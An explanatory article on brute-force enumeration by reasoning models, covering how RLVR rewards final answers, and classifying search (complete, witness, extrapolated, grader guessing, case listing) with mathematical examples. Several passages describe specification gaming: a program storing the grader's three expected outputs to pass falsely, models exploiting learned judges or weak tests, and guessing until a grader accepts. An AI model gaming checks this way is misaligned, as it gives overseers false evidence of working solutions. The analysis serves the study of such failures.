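# Brute-force search by reasoning models: when exploiting a checkable answer is specification gaming

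## Background: searching, checking and how reasoning models are trained

Brute-force search, or enumeration, solves a problem by trying possibilities one after another, with little or no use of the problem's structure, until one passes a check or none remain. Reasoning models, the AI systems that now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, can also work this way. Their developers usually train them with automatic marking that accepts a correct final answer however the model reached it, so a model can sometimes pass by trying possibilities when the person who set the problem hoped for a reasoned argument. Some answers found this way are good solutions, but others are specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving the outcome its author intended.

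### Search spaces and checkers

The search space of a problem is the set of possibilities that a search has to go through. The checker, or verifier, is the procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. To find the divisors of 91 by brute force, a program can search the whole numbers from 1 to 91 and check whether each divides 91 without remainder. It finds 1, 7, 13 and 91 without using any theory of prime numbers. In this example, the program solving the problem runs the checker itself. An examiner who marks a finished answer also runs a checker, which may test something different.

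The method covers every candidate in a finite search space, but the number of candidates can grow very fast. Ten different letters have 3,628,800 possible orders, which an ordinary computer can test in about a second. Twenty different letters have about 2.4 quintillion, and a machine testing a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all.

Reasoning about a problem can often shrink the search space. In the eight queens puzzle, the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If each queen can stand on any of the 64 squares, there are about 281 trillion arrangements to test. The queens are all alike and no two can share a square, which reduces the number to about 4.4 billion. No two can share a row or a column either, which leaves 40,320. A program that tests all 40,320 is still searching by brute force, but over a space about seven billion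 times smaller than the original.

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only requires looking once at each row, column and box. Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, and considers it increasingly important to AI now that training by trial and reward works in general.

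Computer scientists have a formal version of the same idea. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP. Nobody knows whether a computer can also *solve* every problem in NP in polynomial time, which is known as the P versus NP question. In William Gasarch's 2018 poll of researchers, 88% of the 124 respondents believed that the answer is no. If they are right, some of these problems are fundamentally harder to solve than to check, however clever the solver.

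### A worked example

How many integers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 3 or 7?

One solver tests each number from 1 to 999 in turn and counts those divisible by 3 or 7. After 999 tests, the count is 428.

Another solver calculates the answer without testing individual numbers. There are 333 multiples of 3 in the range, because 3 × 333 = 999, and 142 multiples of 7, because 7 × 142 = 994 and the next multiple is too large. Adding these gives 475, but this counts the 47 multiples of 21 twice, because they are divisible by both 3 and 7. So the answer is 333 + 142 − 47 = 428. This method uses the inclusion–exclusion principle.

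A solver can also combine enumeration with reasoning. The pattern of divisibility by 3 and 7 repeats every 21 numbers, and counting finds nine multiples of 3 or 7 in the first 21. The range holds 47 full blocks of 21, which contain 423 multiples, and the remaining twelve numbers, 988 to 999, add five more, giving the same total of 428.

If the limit rises from 999 to a quintillion, inclusion–exclusion still takes three divisions, an addition and a subtraction, while counting at a billion tests a second takes more than thirty years. A solver who understands why the formula works can also adapt it to divisibility by 5 or 11. On the original question, however, a grader who sees only "428" cannot tell which method the solver used, or whether the solver guessed the answer or remembered it from seeing the problem before. The grader can still catch a solver who forgets the overlap and writes 475.

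A grader can't tell that 428 is correct just by looking at it, either. A completed Sudoku can be checked against the rules, but to check a count, a grader must redo the work or already have the answer. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a solver can check directly, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from problems that need privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. Problems of the second kind are easy to mark only because someone has already solved them.

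### Reasoning models and their two ways of searching

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. "Reasoning" is a term of art here, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the scientific dispute over what these models are doing as far from settled.

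OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to show what the approach could do, but the company kept its chains of thought hidden. DeepSeek then released its R1 model with the chains visible. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 of them in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found that they follow a consistent structure. The model restates the problem, works out an interim answer, goes back over that answer, often many times, and then gives a final one. An ordinary language model tends to follow a single approach and stop.

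One of their examples is to count the ways eight people can sit around a round table if three of them insist on sitting together, with rotations counting as the same seating. The correct answer is 720. Treating the three as a block leaves six units, which can be arranged around the table in 120 ways, and the block itself can be ordered in six ways. R1 found 720 on its first pass. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, returned to that idea repeatedly, and got 480 in its twentieth cycle. The model was searching in text, over approaches rather than candidate answers. It had no dependable checker for its attempts and could only see whether their results agreed.

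*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses why a model should need to search in this way. Textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the dead ends, so a model that learns from them sees little of how anyone found the proofs. The paper's example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution fits in a few sentences and uses no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600 or more contestants solved it, and those who did had experimented with the geometry first. Xiang and colleagues argue that o1 and R1 show behaviour consistent with search inside the chain of thought, and the models' visible backtracking supports this modest claim.

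A model can also write out a plain enumeration, such as "3 yes, 4 no, 5 no, 6 yes". At ten tokens a number, the 999 tests in the divisibility problem would take about 10,000 tokens. That fits within the 32,768 tokens per attempt that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) allowed for most of the training they describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a limit they later raised to 65,536. But writing out every test is slow, and one mistake makes the total wrong.

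The other way to search is to write a program, run it and read the result. A loop of a few lines solves the divisibility problem in well under a second, and another could list all 5,040 seatings of eight people around a table and count the 720 that qualify. R1, as Guo and colleagues describe it, could not do this because it had no access to tools, though they listed compilers among the promising additions. Developers now routinely let models run code, so a model that could try a few thousand possibilities in text can try billions with a program.

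### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train language models in several stages. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sorts the later ones by what the model learns from: fine-tuning teaches form from examples, preference tuning teaches taste from a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches judgement from a program. In RLVR, a model receives a reward when an automatic checker accepts its output. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that kept the existing recipe for learning from human preferences but replaced the learned judge with a checking function. A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

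The divisibility problem can illustrate one round of this training, with the settings Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by this method alone.

The training program draws the problem and its stored answer, 428, from a large collection. The model then writes sixteen separate attempts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random, so it may count in one attempt, use inclusion–exclusion in another and forget the overlap in a third.

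The checker extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the stored one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. (A smaller matter is the format reward, which the model collects for putting its reasoning between the required tags.)

Next the program scores each attempt against its group, by the formula

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

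where *r* is the attempt's own reward. Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts say 428. The mean is then 0.25, each accepted attempt scores about +1.7, and each rejected one about −0.6. If all sixteen had received the same verdict, every reward would equal the mean and the problem would teach the model nothing.

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues trained on 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

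Now suppose that three of the four accepted attempts went through the numbers one by one and the fourth used inclusion–exclusion. All four score +1.7, because the formula has no term for the method. Guo and colleagues deliberately based the accuracy reward on the final answer alone and put no constraint on the reasoning, because they hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states more generally that the training objective reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer. How much this favours enumeration depends on how often it succeeds compared with other methods.

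The checkers are mostly simple. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* compared the last number in the response with the answer key. For harder competition problems, it looked for the answer in three formats, because models often ignored the one they had been told to use. In evaluation, accepting more formats sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points, so a checker of this sort can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. For programming problems, the usual checker runs the submitted code on a set of test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists proof-checking software for formal logic, database lookup for factual questions, and the result of the match for games.

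Even a checker that can read the working may not be allowed to give credit for it. The grading prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) lets a language model that marks mathematics consult the reasoning only to judge whether the final answer is trustworthy, and forbids any credit for the quality of the method. By contrast, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model whose developers trained a separate verifier to examine whole proofs because rewards for final answers had limits.

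Developers have good reason to prefer fixed checking programs to learned judges. Guo and colleagues avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the only failure left with a fixed checking program is a solution that passes without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests.

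The count of 428 does not fit that description, because the answer is correct and the solver examined every case. That is enough if the person who set the problem only wanted the number. But if they wanted to test whether the solver understood inclusion–exclusion, or to train a model to use it, the answer earns full marks without showing whether the solver understood or used the method. Has a solver who counts done the task, or exploited the way it is marked?

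## Five kinds of enumeration and what a passed check proves in each

A solver who tests every number from 1 to 999 and counts 428 that meet the condition has good grounds for the answer. Another solver could get the same mark without any grounds by submitting 426, 427 and then 428 to a grader that allows retries. Both methods are brute force because they try possibilities one after another, but they differ in what the final check can show, so it helps to separate five kinds of enumeration on that basis.

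| Kind | What the solver goes through | Who checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete enumeration | Every member of a finite search space | The solver, case by case | The answer for the whole space |
| Witness search | Candidates for one object with a given property | Anyone, on the object itself | That such an object exists |
| Extrapolated enumeration | Some cases of a general claim | The solver, on those cases only | The claim for those cases |
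| Grader search | Answers to submit | The grader | That one answer matches the grader's |
| Case listing | The inputs that the grader will test | The grader, on those inputs | Right outputs for those inputs |

### Complete enumeration: the four colour theorem

Counting to 428 is complete enumeration on a small scale. The best-known large example is the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. There are infinitely many maps, so the proof first replaces them with a finite list.

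Appel and Haken, who completed the proof in 1976, have explained how it does this. If some map needs five colours, then there is a smallest such map, with the fewest countries. If that map contained a country with exactly three neighbours, shrinking the country to a point would give a map with one country fewer, for which four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for it. The original map would then need only four colours, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this sort rules it out.

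In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and tried to rule out each possibility. His argument was right for two, three and four neighbours but wrong for five, and Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake 11 years later. Appel and Haken replaced the failed case with about 1,500 larger arrangements. They had to show that every map contains at least one of these arrangements and that all of them are reducible.

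They used the discharging method to show that no map can avoid the list. Each country with *k* neighbours starts with a charge of 6 − *k*, so a country with five neighbours has +1 and one with eight has −2. On the maps that matter here, where every country has at least five neighbours, the charges add up to 12. Charge is then moved between neighbouring countries by a fixed rule. This leaves the total unchanged, so at least one country must end with positive charge, and a mathematician can list the surroundings that allow this.

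One simple rule moves 1/5 of a unit from each five-neighbour country to each of its neighbours that has seven or more. A five-neighbour country then stays positive only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A seven-neighbour country turns positive only if it touches at least six five-neighbour countries, in which case two of those six touch each other. Countries with eight or more neighbours cannot turn positive. So every such map contains a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six. Neither pair is reducible, so this rule does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken made about 500 changes to their own rule before everything on the resulting list was reducible.

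A computer did the reducibility part. For each arrangement, a program goes through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and tests whether each one extends to the countries inside, if necessary after swapping colours elsewhere on the map. A ring of 14 countries, the largest the proof needs, has 199,291 colourings that differ by more than a renaming of the colours. The final proof contains 1,482 reductions, and the work took 1,200 hours on three computers.

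A complete enumeration proves its conclusion if the list covers every case, the test is right for each case and the computer runs it correctly. For Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, the journal's referees checked the discharging argument from the pair's notes and the reductions with an independent program. Ulrich Schmidt later found an error in the discharging argument, the part that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken corrected this and several other errors in a 1989 book. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes them all as relatively minor. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, in which software checks every logical step. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024) points out that anyone who distrusts that software can run its output through an independent checker simple enough to verify by hand.

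### Whether such a proof explains anything

Some critics doubted that this was a proof. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the theorem is empirical because the proof depends on a fact about equipment, the reliability of computer programs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford, who wanted anyone offering a computer-assisted proof to prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers.

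Tyler Burge, another philosopher, replied that the program only carries out reasoning that its programmers understood and could in principle have done themselves. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) takes Burge's side and compares the computer to memory, since a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma uses it without first testing whether their memory is reliable. A proof can also be too long to survey when computers played no essential part in it. *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* (Baker, 2025) gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Since Gonthier's formal proof of the four-color theorem, little doubt remains that the theorem is correct.

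The complaint about explanation has lasted longer. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that the controversy came from a desire for human understanding, and that there was little doubt about whether the theorem was true. According to *Passages of Proof*, Paul Halmos thought a good proof shows why the theorem holds. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, distinguishes knowing that a theorem is true from knowing why, and reports that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. Paul Erdős would also have been happier without the computer but accepted the proof, remarking that "beggars cannot be choosers" (quoted in *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014)).

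Appel and Haken allowed that there may be no better proof to find, and half a century of work has not proved them wrong. According to Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, every correct proof so far uses a computer. A 1997 proof reduced the list to 633 arrangements. Theirs needs more than 8,200, but it establishes a stronger theorem. They still intend people to read their proof, and say it aims to explain why the result is true. They use a computer where the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the same analysis by hand.

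The discharging argument explains why a finite list is enough, but the proof's only evidence that all 1,482 arrangements are reducible is that a program tested them. The proof therefore fully establishes that four colours are enough but only partly explains why.

### Witness search: Euler's conjecture

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for *n* greater than 2, it takes at least *n* *n*th powers to add up to another *n*th power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, refuted this in two sentences. A direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had found four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power:

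27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A reader can check this by hand. The four terms are 14,348,907, 4,182,119,424, 16,105,100,000 and 41,615,795,893, and both sides equal 61,917,364,224. There are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, but a reader can confirm the result without repeating the search or trusting the computer or the program. Even if the program had been full of mistakes and had found these numbers by luck, they would still disprove Euler's conjecture.

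The gap between finding and checking can be enormous. Braun (2026), in *The fourth known primitive solution*, reports a search that ran for nine months and made 5.4 quintillion comparisons. ("Primitive" means that the numbers have no common factor, so the solution is not a scaled-up copy of a smaller one.) It turned up

719115⁵ + 1331622⁵ + (−1340632)⁵ + 1956213⁵ = 1956878⁵,

which a computer can verify in an instant. Braun did not try every set of four numbers. The program stored sums of two fifth powers in order of size and looked for two sums that add up to *e*⁵, which makes the work grow roughly as the cube of the search limit instead of its fourth power.

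The searcher can even be a system that nobody understands. Buzzard describes how Adam Wagner tested a 2010 conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The conjecture stated that two measurements of a connected graph with *n* points always add up to at least 1 + √(*n* − 1). Wagner had a neural network keep altering a 19-point graph to lower the sum until it fell below the bound. To confirm the counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the two measurements for that graph and add them.

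A witness proves that something exists but may leave all other questions about it open, including how many examples there are. Noam Elkies proved that Euler's conjecture has infinitely many primitive counterexamples for fourth powers and gave a method for generating them. For fifth powers, four counterexamples are known, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A search that finds no witness proves that none exists only if it covered the whole space.

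### Extrapolated enumeration: a formula for primes

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A solver who tested only the first forty cases might wrongly conclude that the formula always gives primes.

A little algebra would have been enough to predict the failure, because the formula equals *n*(*n* + 1) + 41 and both parts are multiples of 41 when *n* = 40. The forty tests were all correct, but they covered only forty values of *n*, and the claim was about infinitely many. A search could have been misleading about Euler's conjecture in the same way, since anyone who tried every sum of four positive fifth powers up to 143⁵ would have found no exception.

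Mathematicians still learn a great deal from unfinished lists. Buzzard describes how two human calculators, Felkel and Vega, published the factors of the whole numbers up to 408,000 in 1776 and 1777. Adrien-Marie Legendre used such tables to guess a formula for roughly how many primes lie below a given number. The formula was essentially right, but proving it took about a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* quotes Gottlob Frege, who thought it was in the nature of mathematics to prefer proof to this kind of confirmation wherever proof is possible.

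Checking some cases is enough when an argument shows that the rest follow from them. Counting in blocks of 21 works for the divisibility problem because divisibility by 3 and 7 depends only on the remainder after division by 21. Without that argument, multiplying the first block's count by the number of blocks would be a guess.

A solver who answers that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime will be marked wrong against an answer key. But when a similar claim is true, a solver who tests forty cases and answers "always" gets full marks, so the marks don't show whether the solver had a proof.

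### Grader search: the odds of a guess

Suppose that the right answer is one of *N* possibilities, all equally likely as far as the solver can tell, and that the grader allows *k* different guesses. The first guess misses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. If it does, the second misses with probability (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except (*N* − *k*)/*N*, so the chance that one of the guesses is right is

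1 − (*N* − *k*)/*N* = *k*/*N*.

Eight guesses at an integer from 0 to 999 succeed 0.8% of the time.

Partial work can help far more than extra guesses. If a solver of the divisibility problem shows only that the answer ends in 28, ten candidates remain: 28, 128, 228 and so on up to 928. One guess then succeeds 10% of the time, and eight guesses succeed 80% of the time. If the grader also replies "too high" or "too low", ten guesses are always enough even for the full thousand candidates, because each guess can halve the range.

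Someone who only needs the number can rely on a trustworthy grader's acceptance. But a lucky guess can mislead an examiner who takes a right answer as a sign of ability, so the size of *N* matters for any mathematics test scored only on final answers.

### Case listing: storing the expected outputs

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes any positive integer *n* and returns how many integers from 1 to *n* are divisible by 3 or 7. The grader runs the program on 10, 21 and 999, for which the right outputs are 4, 9 and 428. A program can pass by storing those three pairs and returning 0 for everything else. For *n* = 22 it returns 0, but the right output is 9.

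The solver may have copied the expected outputs from the test file or worked out each one by careful counting. Either way, the program does not do what the task asked for, so its perfect score is a false pass.

A stored table can be a correct solution when it covers every possible input. For example, a program that returns the number of days in a given month of a non-leap year needs only twelve stored numbers. The table of three counts fails because the task allowed infinitely many inputs.

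### Sound checks and stand-ins

A check is sound for a question if it accepts only outputs that answer it. A sound check may still reject a correct answer because of its format, but that doesn't make a pass less trustworthy. Complete enumeration and witness search use sound checks, as long as the enumeration is complete and the witness is tested correctly. Extrapolated enumeration, grader search and case listing can pass a check that tests only a proxy for what was wanted: forty cases instead of all cases, a matching number instead of the ability to find it, or three tests instead of a general program.

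A stand-in can still be good evidence. If blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand tries, a right answer on the first attempt is hard to attribute to luck. The same check can also be sound for one question and a stand-in for another. Adding up the fifth powers can prove Euler's conjecture false, but it is a poor test of whether a student understands number theory.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a model writes a thousand attempts at a formal proof, and the proof checker rejects 999 of them and accepts one. This is a witness search, because the accepted proof is what we wanted and the failed attempts don't make it any less valid. It resembles grader search in that the model keeps submitting until something passes. Duede and Davey similarly conclude that a transparent proof checker can give us mathematical knowledge even if the system that wrote the proof is opaque and the proof is too complex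 for a person to check.

Repeated sampling is a legitimate way to use a sound checker. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

The same persistence is dangerous when the checker is unsound. Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and let *f* be the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway. If the model stops at the first pass, the accepted attempt is right with probability *p*/(*p* + *f*). Extra attempts make a pass more likely but don't change this probability. For a sound checker, *f* is zero and every pass is genuine. But if the problem is so hard that *p* is one in ten thousand, and weak tests let through one wrong program in every thousand attempts, only about 9% of passes are genuine.

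Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may not capture what the person meant. In Buzzard's example, the task is to find the smallest natural number with some property. The expected answer is something like 37, but "*n*, where *n* is the smallest natural number with the property" is also logically correct. A checker that accepts this answer is sound for the formal question, but the passed check doesn't show that anyone has found the number.

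A bug in a search's bounds can undermine one claim without affecting another. Lander and Parkin claimed that their equation holds and that it is the smallest instance. The equation holds whatever their program did, but the second claim could have been false if the program had skipped any smaller cases. Such bugs are easy to write. In Python, `range(1, 144)` stops at 143, so a programmer who used it to try every total up to 144⁵ would miss the counterexample and report that there was none.

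Braun took precautions against such errors. For each range the search was meant to cover fully, the number of cases processed matched the number expected. The method should also find any positive solution with four different terms exactly three times, because four terms can be split into two pairs in three ways. The known solutions did turn up the expected number of times. Braun still does not rule out hardware faults entirely. These precautions make it much more credible that the search was complete, but the new solution does not depend on them.

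Presenting a solution as the only one adds a claim about every other candidate. From 1966 until 1996, mathematicians knew of one primitive solution to the fifth-power equation, and anyone who called it unique would have been extrapolating. Braun's search, which allowed negative numbers, fully covered the range up to *e* = 1.45 million, which contains three primitive solutions. The fourth known solution lies beyond that, in a range the search covered only in part, so it may not be the fourth in order of size.

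The same gap can appear in a school exercise. A solver looking for the positive whole numbers that satisfy *x*² = 2ˣ might try 1 and 2, find that 2 works, and stop, missing 4. On a problem with only one solution, the same approach would get full marks, because the answer key contains the number but not the reason there are no others.

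## Whether exhaustive search is a form of reasoning

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered exactly by 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program that tries every arrangement will eventually find this. A quicker way is to notice that the removed corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

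Both methods prove that the dominoes cannot cover the board, yet it is tempting to call only the second one reasoning. An argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Reasoning reaches a conclusion through grounds that show why it holds.
2. Exhaustive search shows only that a conclusion holds.
3. So exhaustive search is not reasoning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

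### Objections to the premises

The first premise excludes much ordinary reasoning. If a detective knows that one of four people took some money and clears three of them, the detective can, without learning the motive, soundly conclude that the fourth person took it.

Logicians call the general pattern proof by cases. If either A or B is true, and C follows from each of them, then C is true. Mathematicians use this rule whenever they treat even and odd numbers separately, and it allows any number of cases. Complete enumeration applies it to every member of a finite space. Even a mechanical test can be a deduction. For example, 14 is 2 × 7, so 7 divides 14. A defender of the argument could object that each case in a textbook proof takes some thought, while a program only repeats a mechanical test, but the deduction is as valid the 999th time as the first.

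Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why, and allowed deductions of both kinds. In one of his examples, someone infers that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, although their nearness explains the lack of twinkling. The first premise therefore describes explanation better than reasoning. With that correction, the argument shows only that exhaustive search does not explain why an answer is correct, which was the lasting complaint about the four colour proof.

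An exhaustive search can sometimes explain a result as well as establish it. Checking that none of the numbers from 2 to 6 divides 7 fully explains why 7 is prime, because that is what "prime" means. In the domino problem, however, a list of failed arrangements leaves out the colours of the squares, which explain why every arrangement fails and also settle the question for a board with a hundred squares on each side.

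Another objection to the second premise is that somebody has to choose what to search. In the eight queens puzzle, cutting 281 trillion arrangements to 40,320 requires seeing why the others could not work or need not be counted separately. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that this was preparation and that the search itself explained nothing. But long proofs also contain routine calculation, and nobody removes it before deciding whether the whole proof is a piece of reasoning. For an AI system, it does matter who made the choice, because a model that works out which 40,320 arrangements to test has done more than one that runs a loop someone described in the prompt.

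The conclusion is right about extrapolating from enumerated cases, but the reason is simpler. Forty primes in a row are not adequate grounds, explanatory or otherwise, for claiming that the pattern always holds.

### Searching with and without intelligence

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by search. They therefore did not accept the contrast between searching and reasoning. On their account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test.

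One way to solve 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15 is to substitute numbers until 4 works. Another is to subtract 2*x* from both sides, then subtract 3, then divide by 3. Newell and Simon counted the second method as search too, but with only one branch, because each step removes a difference between the current equation and the form "*x* = something".

Most problems have more branches. With ten options at each step and a solution twenty steps away, there are 10²⁰ paths. A solver who can dismiss all but two options at each step has about a million paths left. Newell and Simon thought intelligence lay in this kind of selection, and that the task of intelligence was "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". They noted that some chess programs examined a million branches or more, while the strongest grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred, so the amount of search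 did not measure intelligence.

They also thought brute force was unlikely to produce good chess, but they underestimated hardware. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 while examining around 200 million positions a second, although it also relied on chess knowledge its developers had built in.

The cut chessboard was another of their examples. They would have thought highly of a system that found the colour argument, but suspected that it would still be searching, through ways of representing the problem instead of arrangements of dominoes. On this view, blind enumeration is problem solving by a solver that knows nothing useful about the problem.

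The philosopher Ned Block asked whether intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match the exchange so far. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

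Nobody could build this machine from ordinary matter, because by Block's rough figures it would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a definition of intelligence. He also considered a definition, borrowing from Newell and Simon, that requires a system to avert exponential search. If "avert" means avoid altogether, humans may fail, because our methods may also become unworkable on long enough problems. If it means postpone for long enough, some version of the lookup machine may pass. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

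Block's example is about stored answers, which limits what it can show about enumeration. Every clever remark the machine prints is one a programmer thought of earlier. Block compares this to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. A program that tests the numbers from 1 to 999 isn't copying anyone, and its programmer doesn't have to know that the answer is 428. The example applies more directly to a model that remembers an answer from its training data. It still supports the general point that an answer is evidence of intelligence only if the system produced it in the right sort of way.

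### What a search can prove

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, ask how far brute force can go in mathematics. They argue that AI's successes up to then came from generating candidates and testing them, and that this method can settle only statements of low logical complexity.

The logical complexity of a statement about whole numbers depends on how it combines "there is" with "for every". A Σ⁰₁ statement ("sigma-zero-one") claims that there is a number with some property that a computer can check in finite time. The claim that some fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers has this form, since a single number can encode all five numbers involved. If a Σ⁰₁ statement is true, a long enough search will find such a number and so prove the statement.

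A Π⁰₁ statement ("pi-zero-one") claims that every number has a property that can be checked for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Testing even numbers one at a time could refute it by finding an exception, but could never prove it. The twin prime conjecture is more complex. It says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, so testing cases can neither prove nor refute it.

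One of Dean and Naibo's examples concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved by computer that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. Their program also found a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 that avoids such triples, so 7,825 is the smallest number for which this holds. The record of the proof for 7,825 takes up more than 200 terabytes.

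Even this program did not test the colourings one at a time, since there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ of them. It could rule out huge numbers of them at once. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, so the program can discard every colouring in which all three are red. Dean and Naibo still call the method brute force, because the program does not use the meaning of its formulas and no human could follow all its steps.

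Dean and Naibo say the same of FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote short programs. One task was to build a large cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, on an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The grid contains more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of points. After about 2.5 million rounds of writing and scoring programs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. They leave open whether this success has an explanation or was good luck.

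Dean and Naibo expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", because many famous open problems are more complex than Σ⁰₁. But they acknowledged that "this statement has a formal proof" is itself a Σ⁰₁ claim, however complex the statement, because a formal proof is a finite text that a computer can check. A search can therefore look for a proof instead of testing cases. They thought that this made little practical difference, and that if AI ever solved a famous problem this way, it might not be for a long time.

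### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map sends different points to different places when they are close enough together. The conjecture is that the map then sends any two different points to different places, and that another polynomial map undoes it.

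On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge said that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by Claude Fable, an AI system, had led to the map. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

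*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three points go to the same place, the map has no inverse. The third formula is easiest to check. It gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second point and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 at the third. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle and extended it to every larger number of variables. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

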